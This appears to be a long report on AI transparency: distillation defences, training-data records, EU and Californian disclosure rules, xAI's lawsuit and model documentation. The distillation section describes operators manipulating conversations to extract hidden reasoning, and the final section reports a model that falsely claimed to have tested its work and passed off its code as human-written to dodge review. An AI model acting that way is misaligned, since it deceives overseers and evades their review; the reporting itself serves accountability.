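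Honest companies unfairly bear more of this risk, which is one of the better arguments for making disclosure compulsory. But silence gives a company only limited protection. Once a lawsuit starts, a US court can order the company to hand over its records, and a company that hid a known risk may fare worse than one that disclosed it. A lawyer should check the wording of a disclosure, but shouldn't be the only person who decides whether to make it.

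### Copying a model through its outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely do this with their own models but object when outsiders do it without permission, often through networks of fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes a campaign of more than 13 million exchanges to the Chinese company MiniMax. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that keeping the weights private does not protect a model from distillation, because the student learns from the teacher's answers.

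Written reasoning is especially useful to someone copying a model because it contains the steps as well as the result. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and that those trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. This is the main reason developers now show users summaries.

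They also try to stop people from getting the full text by other means. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated conversations to extract the hidden reasoning, without breaking into its systems. In OpenAI's own tests, such attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%.

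OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats the practice as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the leading developers' industry body, says that a student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. That is plausible, since a student trained only on answers to coding problems never learns what to refuse. But all of these organisations sell models or represent companies that do, and a copy would compete with those companies' products.

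O'Shei replies that users pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise models that work on their own, since it often gives the first sign that something is going wrong. OpenAI's research on monitoring, described in the previous section, supports this. The protections also inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic acknowledges legitimate reasons to edit the conversation around a model's reasoning, but no longer allows it for any account using its newest models through the API.

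The language-model company can limit the damage by testing its summaries. For example, it could collect 200 runs in which the full reasoning shows the model departing from its instructions, and give a reader only the summaries. If the reader notices the problem in 120 of them, the other 80 summaries don't show it clearly enough. The company can then require every summary to mention any departure from instructions, and repeat the test. It can also store the full reasoning for 90 days and let an independent investigator read it if a customer reports an incident. Neither measure would give much help to someone trying to copy the model.

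### Giving different audiences different amounts

The same approach works for most sensitive information. The company publishes what it can and gives the rest to people who need it and have agreed to keep it confidential.

| Information | Public | Customers | Regulator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Summary with the main sources | Answers about named websites | Full list of sources | Searches of the text itself |
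| Training compute | A range | A figure within a factor of two | Exact figure | Training logs |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Results and an outline of the method | Also the safeguards to add | Full report | Prompts, and the model without safeguards |
| Written reasoning | How the company uses and protects it | Summaries of their own runs | Full text for a reported incident | A random sample |
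| Weights | None | None | Access for testing | Access on the company's computers |

California's SB 53 lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Incident reports that developers send to the state are exempt from public-records requests.

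The language-model company's planned model is below the SB 53 threshold, but the company could adopt the same rules voluntarily. For example, if it removes a passage from its report on network attacks, it could write: "To protect public safety, we removed 120 words naming the software flaws used in this test. The model exploited 3 of the 20 flaws. Our auditor has read the full passage." Readers would still learn the result and who had checked it.

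If the company left out the last sentence, it would have the problem Partnership on AI describes, in which private disclosure leaves the public no better informed. A disclosure tier also protects nobody if the people given access never look at the material, so the company should ask each regulator and auditor to confirm what they have examined, and should publish their answers.

### A test for each item

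Before withholding anything, the developer answers three questions in writing: who would be harmed by its release, who needs it, and whether a smaller audience could check it on behalf of those who need it. The table shows how these questions apply to the three developers.

| Item | Who is harmed by release | Who needs it | Can a smaller audience check it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model that can attack networks | Anyone it could be used against | Researchers studying its internals | Yes, on the company's computers | Withhold |
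| Prices paid for licensed text | The company and the publishers, in later negotiations | Authors who want a fair share | Partly, through a regulator or authors' body | Name the sources, withhold the prices |
| Error rate on health questions | Only the company, through lost sales | Anyone with a symptom | No, too many people rely on it | Publish |
| The lender's full scorecard | The lender, if applicants misstate facts it can't verify | Refused applicants, who need their own reasons | Yes, a regulator | Withhold, but explain each refusal |
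| Name of the customer-service firm's base model | The firm, if competitors copy its choice | Shops that want to look up the training data | Yes, the shops, under contract | Tell the shops |

Lost sales don't count as harm if customers would leave because they learned something true about the model. If they did count, the company could justify withholding every bad result.

Intercom's refusal to name its base model only partly passes this test. Intercom has a reasonable argument for not telling competitors, but that doesn't justify withholding the name from a shop that has signed a confidentiality agreement. Its plan to switch base models over time is a reason to update the information, and the contract can require Intercom to notify the shop of each change.

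## Recording training data and publishing a summary

The language-model company plans to publish a summary of its training data and to answer questions about individual websites. It can't do either well unless it keeps records from the first day of collection.

### What to write down

Suppose the company's crawler, a program that visits websites and copies their pages, is called AcornBot. In March 2026 it collects a batch of web pages, and the company writes this record:

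| Record | Entry for the batch |
|---|---|
| Source | The full web address of each page, stored with its text |
| Date and version | Collected 2–29 March 2026, saved as batch 7 |
| Licence | No agreement with the sites; their terms of use saved where AcornBot found them |
| Crawler | AcornBot 2.1, run by the company |
| Opt-outs | A copy of each site's robots.txt file, which lists pages that crawlers should leave alone, from the day of the visit |
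| Filters | Code and settings of each filter, and how many pages it removed |
| Personal data | Email addresses and phone numbers masked, names left in |
| Synthetic data | None generated for this batch; otherwise, the model and prompts used |
| Reason for inclusion | Too little Polish and Czech news in batches 1–6; name of the person who decided, with the date |

Data lineage also covers what happens to the batch after collection. Suppose AcornBot collected 500 million pages, and the company removed 10 million whose publishers opted out after the crawl, 220 million duplicates, 150 million that failed a quality filter and 5 million with suspected illegal content. That leaves 115 million. If the training set contains 118 million pages from batch 7, somebody has skipped a filter or added pages, and the company can find the mistake before training. At each step the company also saves a hash,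 a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. These records let staff look up a website and see which of its pages the company used and why it dropped the others.

The practice goes back to datasheets for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. A Virginia General Assembly brief explains that they based the idea on electronics, where manufacturers supply detailed information about components. A dataset's creators record why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what people can use it for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. One datasheet is enough for a dataset that a small team assembled for a single purpose, but a language-model company combines many datasets and keeps changing them, so it also needs a record for each batch.

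### Why these facts are hard to rebuild

Websites change their robots.txt files, so unless the company kept copies, it may be unable to show a year later what AcornBot had permission to read. Testing the finished model reveals little about its sources, and the documentation for other people's datasets is often incomplete or wrong. MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* reports on an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets from popular hosting sites. More than 70% omitted some licensing information, and about half contained errors.

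Incomplete answers can also hurt a developer in court. In a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used to train its AI. The judge said the idea that there were only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Whether or not nine is correct, a company with good lineage records could search them to support its answer.

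### What goes into the EU summary

Providers of general-purpose models have to use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not documents that a finished model looks up while answering.

| Part of the template | What the provider fills in |
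|---|---|
| Provider and model | Contact details, model versions covered, release date in the EU, and any general-purpose model it modified, with a link to that model's summary |
| Size and content | For text, images, audio and video separately: one of three size ranges, and the types of content |
| General characteristics | Month of the latest data, whether training continues on new data, languages, and other features such as regional coverage |
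| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one (over 3% of the public data of its type), and a description of the rest |
| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a description |
| Crawled data | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; months of collection; kinds of site and content; the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
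| User data | Whether the provider trained on conversations with its models or data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Other data | A description, for example of digitised books or labels from paid workers |
| Opt-outs | How the provider respected publishers' refusals |
| Illegal content | How the provider avoided or removed it |

The size ranges are broad. For text, the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Providers can give more detail. In its summary for Apertus v1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) ticked "more than 10 trillion" and added the actual figure, 17 trillion.

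The list of domains (names such as example.com) is probably the most useful part for publishers. Even a short list can cover a good share of the data. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* gives the example of MassiveWeb, a Google DeepMind dataset whose top 20 domains made up 15% of the text.

But the list will rarely include small sites. If the language-model company crawls 4 million domains, it has to name 400,000 of them. A small or medium-sized company with the same crawl would have to name only 1,000. The Commission recommends that a provider tell rightsholders who ask whether it used content from an unlisted site, but doesn't require this.

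The list also covers only crawling by the provider or on its behalf. A provider that downloads its web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies much of the web, just names the dataset and links to it. Publishers can search that dataset only if they know which edition the provider used.

Earlier proposals called for more disclosure. Open Future (2024), an advocacy group, wanted developers to disclose how their crawlers choose which links to follow. The AI Office's draft template (2025) would have required the overall size of licensed data and a list of the largest private datasets. The Commission justifies the limited disclosure of licensed data by noting that the rightsholders are parties to the contracts. That is reasonable for publishers, but researchers and customers don't have those contracts.

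### What California requires

AB 2013's disclosure duty is now section 3111 of the California Civil Code. It lists twelve categories, most of which have only a rough equivalent in the EU template:

| AB 2013 category | Closest part of the EU template |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Named datasets and top domains |
| How the datasets further the system's purpose | None |
| Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | Size ranges |
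| Types of data points (for labelled data, the types of labels) | Types of content |
| Whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, or are entirely in the public domain | No direct question |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Licensed and other private datasets |
| Whether they include personal information | No direct question |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information (facts about groups of consumers, without identities) | None |
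| Cleaning and other processing, and its purpose | Only opt-outs and illegal content |
| Period of collection, and whether it continues | Months of crawling and latest data |
| When the developer first used the datasets | None |
| Whether it used synthetic data | The same, plus which models generated it |

California requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets, but it doesn't define that phrase or provide a form. It also doesn't require domain lists, crawler names or opt-out measures. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators replaced "description of each dataset" with "high-level summary", but the firm still doubts that one summary of all the datasets is enough.

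The law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic published early statements under the law, and that neither names a single dataset. OpenAI disclosed that its training data include "data that may be protected by copyright", which gives a publisher almost no information because the same is true of most of the web.

The language-model company can write both documents from the same batch records. The customer-service firm probably needs only the Californian document, which can be short and still precise. The firm might write that it fine-tuned its model on 1.8 million support conversations from 140 shops, collected under contract between January 2023 and June 2026 and first used in July 2026. It would add that it replaced names and addresses with placeholders, that some personal details may remain, and that it used no synthetic data. It would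 also say where to find the base model's summary.

### A web crawl described twice

The language-model company could describe its crawl in either of these ways:

| Field | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler | "Industry-standard web crawlers" | "AcornBot 2.1, run by us. Sites can block it by that name." |
| Behaviour | "We respect publishers' choices." | "AcornBot obeyed robots.txt. It did not log in, solve captchas or bypass paywalls." |
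| Period | "Some data was collected up to 2026." | "01/2026 to 08/2026" |
| Content | "Diverse publicly available content" | "31% news and magazines, 24% forums, 19% reference and education, 26% other. 58% is in English and 27% in other EU languages." |
| Domains | "Publicly accessible websites" | "A file of 400,000 domains, with each one's share of the text, and a form for asking about any other site" |
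| Opt-outs | "We may filter out sites that opt out." | "We removed 31,000 domains that opted out between our visit and 1 September 2026, when training began." |
| Common Crawl | "Common Crawl" | "The February 2026 edition, English and German pages only", with a link |

Outsiders can check the usable entries, whereas nobody could disprove "we respect publishers' choices". For example, a site owner could prove the company wrong with server logs that show AcornBot opening forbidden pages. The usable version still omits how the quality filter works and how often the model saw each source, which are probably more useful to a competitor than the crawler's name.

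Providers must publish the summary by the time they release the model in the EU, on their own website and wherever they distribute the model. If they train it further, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. *Recommendations* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) advises using the summary's official title, so that people can find it, and keeping old versions available. It also recommends writing "not applicable" where a question doesn't apply, because readers can't tell what a blank field means.

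### How good the published summaries are

To study five early summaries, Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template into 242 checks. Each check scores 1 for sufficient information, 0.5 for partly sufficient and 0 for insufficient, and important questions carry more weight. The transparency scale combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness scale combines accessibility and comprehension, and is meant to show whether people could act on the document.

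| Summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik (SpeakLeash, a Polish open project) | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33% | 25% |

Bielik lost points for referring readers to other papers for details of its public datasets. Some of the other differences arise because the method skips questions that don't apply, so a developer that crawls the web itself has more ways to lose points. Bria trained only on licensed data, so it had little to disclose. Most of the crawling questions didn't apply to Apertus or SmolLM3, but they did apply to Bielik, which scored only 51% for usefulness in that part.

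The researchers also counted optional fields as mandatory, so a provider can lose points without breaking the law. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the result, which is weaker than two people scoring independently. They hadn't yet tested their scales with publishers or other people who might use the summaries.

By December, the AI Accountability Lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries it had found:

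| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Bria AI | 2 | B+ | A+ |
| Adobe | 1 | C+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA | 2 | C+ to B | C+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |
| Midjourney | 1 | D | D+ |

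Only 15 of the 64 got a B or better for transparency. Of the 46 models for which the lab could find no summary, 14 are Google's, four are IBM's and two are Writer's, even though IBM and Writer took the top two places in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company can evidently disclose a lot and still not publish the form that the law requires, or publish it where it is hard to find.

The lab had found 39 summaries by early August, when the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. The total has since doubled, but grades have stayed low. More companies have probably published because they can now be fined, though the lab has also had longer to search.

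The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the most common faults. Most providers that used Common Crawl didn't specify the edition. None listed the domains they crawled, though the template requires it, and some, including Mistral, left out the names of their crawlers, which site owners need to block them. Google covered whole families of models in one document, so readers couldn't tell which data went into which model. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, which doesn't establish whether it used them. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation.

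### Openness, size or legal risk?

Publishing training data makes a bigger difference to a developer's grade than being small or open. The Swiss AI Initiative, for example, has little left to hide in a summary because anyone can already inspect Apertus's training data. The developers with the best grades are mostly small and open, but neither trait explains the grades very well. DeepSeek, Mistral and Microsoft (with Phi-4) all released weights and got poor or middling grades. Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* had already found barely any information about training data in earlier open releases such as Llama 2 and Falcon.

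Company size explains even less. Midjourney is small and did badly, while NVIDIA, one of the world's largest companies, got a B for its latest Nemotron models. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) points out that lack of money or staff isn't a convincing excuse for the largest developers, since small teams have written good summaries. It attributes the secrecy to competition and fear of liability.

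Both explanations are plausible. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries it had assessed by August mentioned the data sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training. Bria, which avoids most of the legal risk by using licensed data, did well. NVIDIA earns most of its money from chips, so it would lose less than OpenAI if rivals learned how it trains its models. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but not of GPT-4's. By GPT-4's release, the commercial stakes and the legal risk had both grown, so we can't tell from this change which mattered more.

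### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes xAI's arguments against the law. xAI claims that the law forces it to speak about how it builds its Grok models, which would violate its right to free speech unless the state has a compelling reason and a closely tailored rule. It also claims that the law is too vague, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. It says rivals could learn which data to collect from even a partial list of sources.

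California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, which courts protect less strongly than other speech. The attorney general calls this "classic commercial speech" in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state adds that xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, and that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). AI researchers filed a brief supporting the state, arguing that undisclosed data can contain personal information, illegal material and test questions (MLex, 2026,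 *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*).

The appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief. The lower court has paused the main case until the appeal is over.

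The strength of xAI's objections depends largely on how detailed a "high-level summary" has to be. xAI has already published a statement that lists only broad groups of data, such as public internet data. If that is enough, it's hard to see which secret xAI has lost, but if more detail is required, xAI can fairly complain that the statute doesn't specify how much.

### Is a summary worth having?

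Some critics who want more accountability doubt that summaries will provide it. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that people can't contest a dataset if they know what is in it but not why. For example, developers don't disclose how their crawlers decide which pages to collect first, and research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Documentation written afterwards also makes a messy process look orderly, so readers can't see that the developer could have chosen differently. Orr interviewed dataset creators about this process for *The social construction of datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024).

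Orr is right about the EU template, which has no field for reasons. AB 2013 requires a description of how the datasets further the system's purpose, but a company can satisfy that with a sentence. The language-model company could do better with little extra work by publishing the reasons from its batch records, such as the shortage of Polish and Czech news. Because it wrote them at the time, they would also be free of the tidying-up that Orr describes. It might have to leave out a few that reveal its methods.

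Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, identify three gaps between what disclosure laws promise and what they deliver. The specification gap is between the purpose of a law and the information it requires:

| Purpose | Minimum needed | Do disclosure laws provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Know whether training data include personal information | A description | Yes |
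| Find out whether a developer used a particular book or person's details | A yes-or-no search of the data | No |
| Judge whether the data represent a group of people fairly | A random sample, or all the data | No |

Developers can be required to publish a summary without anyone checking its accuracy. Shen and colleagues compare AI summaries to American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, but it later stopped random checks. California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the general consumer law that probably applies allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Copyright lawsuits can cost far more, so it may be rational for developers to disclose little. However, California appears to be taking enforcement more seriously than this suggests, since its Justice Department has requested money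 to monitor the disclosures.

The impact gap arises when published information does not change what developers do or what the public understands. It is the hardest gap to assess because the summaries are so new.

Defenders of disclosure can accept much of this criticism. Hugging Face's *AI Data Transparency Remarks for NAIAC Panel* concedes that minimal information about sources isn't enough for full accountability, but argues that other forms of regulation depend on it. For example, Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* notes that people who want a developer to remove their personal data from future versions of a dataset first need to know that the developer has it. If a summary names the forum they post on, they at least know which developer to ask.

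The language-model company could offer a yes-or-no search, without waiting for a law to require it, that tells people whether its training data includes their web pages or personal details. Because the company stores each page's address, a site owner who fills in the search form could learn that it used 212 pages from the site, all collected in March 2026. For personal details, the company would have to search the text itself and confirm who is asking, since otherwise anyone could use the service to look up a stranger.

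## Documenting the finished model

Besides a summary of the training data, customers, regulators and researchers need to know what the finished model can do and where it fails, in enough detail to act on. Suppose the language-model company calls its model Acorn and writes, "In 1,000 test conversations about refunds, Acorn 1.0 invented a refund rule in 23. Have a person approve refunds above €50." A shop can follow the advice, a regulator can ask to see the 23 conversations, and a researcher can repeat the test. A warning that "the model may produce inaccurate information" wouldn't help any of them make a decision, because it is true of every language model.

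### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as documents of a page or two with fixed headings, such as intended use, training data, test results and ethical considerations. They also wanted developers to break down results by group. Their example card, for a model that detects smiles, gave separate error rates by age and gender. The format then moved to Hugging Face, where a card is a text file with a header that software can read (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*).

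A model card covers only the model, which became too narrow once companies were selling chatbots that combine a model with instructions, filters and tools. A system card describes the model together with its safeguards, and usually includes tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023. The two terms are no longer clearly distinguished, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) treats them as synonyms. Whichever term a developer uses, readers need to know whether each result is for the model alone or with its safeguards.

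### The EU's Model Documentation Form

Providers that follow the EU's code of practice can keep their documentation in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Each field has tick boxes showing whether it is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream firms that build the model into their own products. Providers give downstream firms their part without being asked, but the AI Office and national authorities have to request theirs.

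| Group of fields | Downstream firms, unasked | Authorities only, on request |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider, model name and versions, release dates, any base model | Proof of authenticity, such as a hash of the files |
| Model properties | Architecture, types and maximum sizes of input and output, a range for the number of weights | Exact number of weights, main design choices |
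| Distribution and licences | How to get the model, type of licence, other material on offer, such as code | Links to the licences, all EU distribution channels |
| Use | Acceptable-use policy, intended or forbidden uses, suitable products, hardware and software needed | Nothing more |
| Training process | Nothing | Stages of training, what each one optimised, reasons for the main choices |
| Data | Types, broad kinds of source, processing | How the provider obtained and selected the data, amounts, checks for illegal content and bias |
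| Computing power | Nothing | Length of training, number of operations, method of measurement |
| Energy | Nothing | Energy used in training, computing power needed to run a sample task |

Some authorities also get more precise figures than others. The language-model company would report 2.4 × 10²⁵ training operations to the AI Office but only the order of magnitude, 10²⁵, to a national authority. The AI Office would be told that Acorn has 200 billion weights, while everyone else would be given a range of 100 to 500 billion.

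The customer-service firm would have to request the computing figure it needs for the EU's one-third rule. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories respond to such requests by giving downstream firms any further information those firms need to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. Signatories can protect their trade secrets. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its own requests and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities send their requests through the AI Office.

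The form recommends 200 words on how and why the provider made its main training choices, so Orr's complaint that public data summaries leave out a developer's reasons doesn't apply here. But only authorities can read this explanation.

The form has no field for test results. Providers of models with systemic risk document their tests under the code's safety chapter, but other providers could complete every field without recording how often their models are wrong.

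### California's transparency report

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, sets out what a frontier developer must publish with each new model:

- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports and the types of output it produces
- the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use

All of this would fit on half a page. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and anything else it did to follow its own safety framework. Even with these summaries, a shop couldn't learn from the report how well the model handles refunds.

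Acorn is below California's threshold, but the company can prepare for a larger successor by storing each fact once and using it in every document that needs it. Release dates and intended uses, for example, belong in both the EU form and the Californian report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes reports on models that companies use internally. The paper says each extra report would probably cost comparatively little for developers that already produce model cards and test results, but it doesn't measure the cost.

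### Reporting a test result

Neither document includes ordinary test results, so the company has to decide how to report them. For example, Acorn might pass 78 of 100 customer-service tasks.

| What a reader needs | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | "Acorn" | "acorn-1.0.3, the version customers receive" |
| Tasks | "Customer-service tasks" | "100 refund and delivery requests, written for this test after training ended; three examples below" |
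| Prompts and tools | "Standard settings" | "Full prompt in the appendix. Acorn could look up orders and issue refunds, in at most 20 steps." |
| Attempts | "Best results" | "One attempt per task" |
| Scoring rule | "Resolved" | "Correct refund and correct reply. Software checked the refunds. Two people checked the replies and agreed on 94." |
| Uncertainty | None | "78%, with a 95% interval of 69% to 85%" |
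| Safeguards | "Safeguards in place" | "All on, as for customers. With them off, Acorn passed 80." |

The interval comes from Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest method for small samples:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of tasks passed (0.78), n is the number of tasks (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A rival's advertised score of 82% would fall inside Acorn's interval, and the rival's score is uncertain too. If the rival also ran 100 tasks, the 4-point difference has an interval of roughly −7 to +15 points, so Acorn may be the better model. With the same scores, each company would need about 770 tasks for that interval to exclude zero. If real customers write angrier or less clear messages than the testers did, Acorn's true success rate could be well below 69%, the bottom of its interval.

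Repeated attempts can raise a score dramatically. If a model has a chance p of passing each task, its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 40% chance of passing a task on each attempt would pass 92% of tasks if it had five attempts at each (1 − 0.6⁵). The real gain is usually smaller, because some tasks are too hard for the model however many attempts it gets. A shop's customer gets only the first attempt, so the shop needs the 40% figure.

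Whether the safeguards should be on during testing depends on what the reader needs to know. A shop that plans to use the model wants the score with them on, because it will use the model that way. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities also needs the score with them off, since someone may find a way around them.

Published results often omit the exact version of the model that was tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine give their models dated or otherwise distinct version names, and seven publish safety scores, but only Anthropic names the exact version it tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gave results for "gpt-5-thinking", but customers could choose versions with names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, so they couldn't tell which version had produced the scores. A model's behavior can also depend on who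 sells access to it. For example, Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, so the same model may refuse more requests there.

### A reporting standard, and how far practice falls short

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Most of their checklist applies to any test, and it includes everything in Acorn's table. It also covers how a developer interprets its results:

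- which results would show that the model has a dangerous ability, or rule it out
- how people did on the same test, and who they were
- how long the developer had to study the results before release
- any notable disagreement about what the results mean

These items make it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer can meet it with a poorly designed test, but readers would be able to see the weakness.

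*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent audit, collected about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models from developers' own cards, leaderboards and other public sources. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model and test measure. The temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing for 94%. For tests of models working as agents, the researchers never found the plan the model followed or the limits on its run.

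In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. The true figures are probably a little higher, because some of these settings may be in documents that the researchers' software didn't read, but a customer comparing two models would have to find those documents too.

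Missing settings matter because scores for the same test often disagree. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations reported the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether one organisation made a mistake or gave the model more help. Common benchmark practices also often fail to quantify uncertainty properly, which Executive Gov reports is partly why NIST published guidance in 2026.

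### What model cards leave out

An early large study, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Most models with many downloads had a card, but some cards were much more informative than others. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on test results, limitations and environmental impact much less often. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Downloads of these models tended to rise afterwards, though the link was only moderate.

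Chae and colleagues found that 99.6% of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models in January 2026 had a model card. Three-quarters included some safety information, but often this was just a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without the tests or conditions behind it. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a card covered. The developer's identity predicted coverage much better, which suggests that demand from users does little to improve documentation. The researchers measured coverage by counting keywords, so a card could score well by mentioning many risks without giving any useful information about them.

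*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 43 ethical requirements drawn largely from guidelines and documentation frameworks. The five cards that earlier studies had praised met 13 of the requirements between them, and the five for trending models met 11. None explained where, how and when the developer obtained and processed its training data, or how it logged data from users. The sample is small, but if even the praised cards omit this information, typical cards probably do too.

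The missing information about user data is easy to supply. Acorn's card could include this statement: "We store conversations for 30 days to investigate abuse, and do not train on them. Customers who run Acorn on their own computers send us no data." A shop needs to know this before it lets its customers type their addresses into a chat window.

Cards for fine-tuned models also rarely cover more than one training run. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) surveyed 300 of these models in October 2026. In a random sample of 200, half the cards used a template that training software fills in automatically. Most cards in that sample gave test scores, but only three reported results from more than one run. None of the cards in the survey reported how often training fails.

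The same training procedure can produce a good model one time and a useless one the next, which matters to the customer-service firm if it retrains its model every few months. Choi and colleagues repeatedly trained one model to detect invented answers, changing only the random starting point. Most runs scored about 0.97 out of 1, but about one in five fell below the required level and several did little better than guessing, which the average score would not have shown.

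To be reasonably sure that fewer than 5% of its runs fail, the firm would need about 60 runs without a failure, which would be expensive for a large model. The firm may be better off testing every retrained model before release and recording in the model card how many it discarded.

### A system card from June 2026

The leading developers' documentation is far longer than a typical model card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products that use the same weights, is 319 pages long. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is on general release, while Mythos 5 is available only to selected partners.

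The card includes many unfavorable findings about the model. Anthropic reports that some of the model's responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse, and that its written reasoning was harder to interpret than that of earlier models. In one case the model claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it hadn't. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic also concluded that the model was not capable enough to cross the company's threshold for help with new kinds of biological or chemical weapon, but called this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models". A regulator who knows the decision was close can ask for the evidence behind it.

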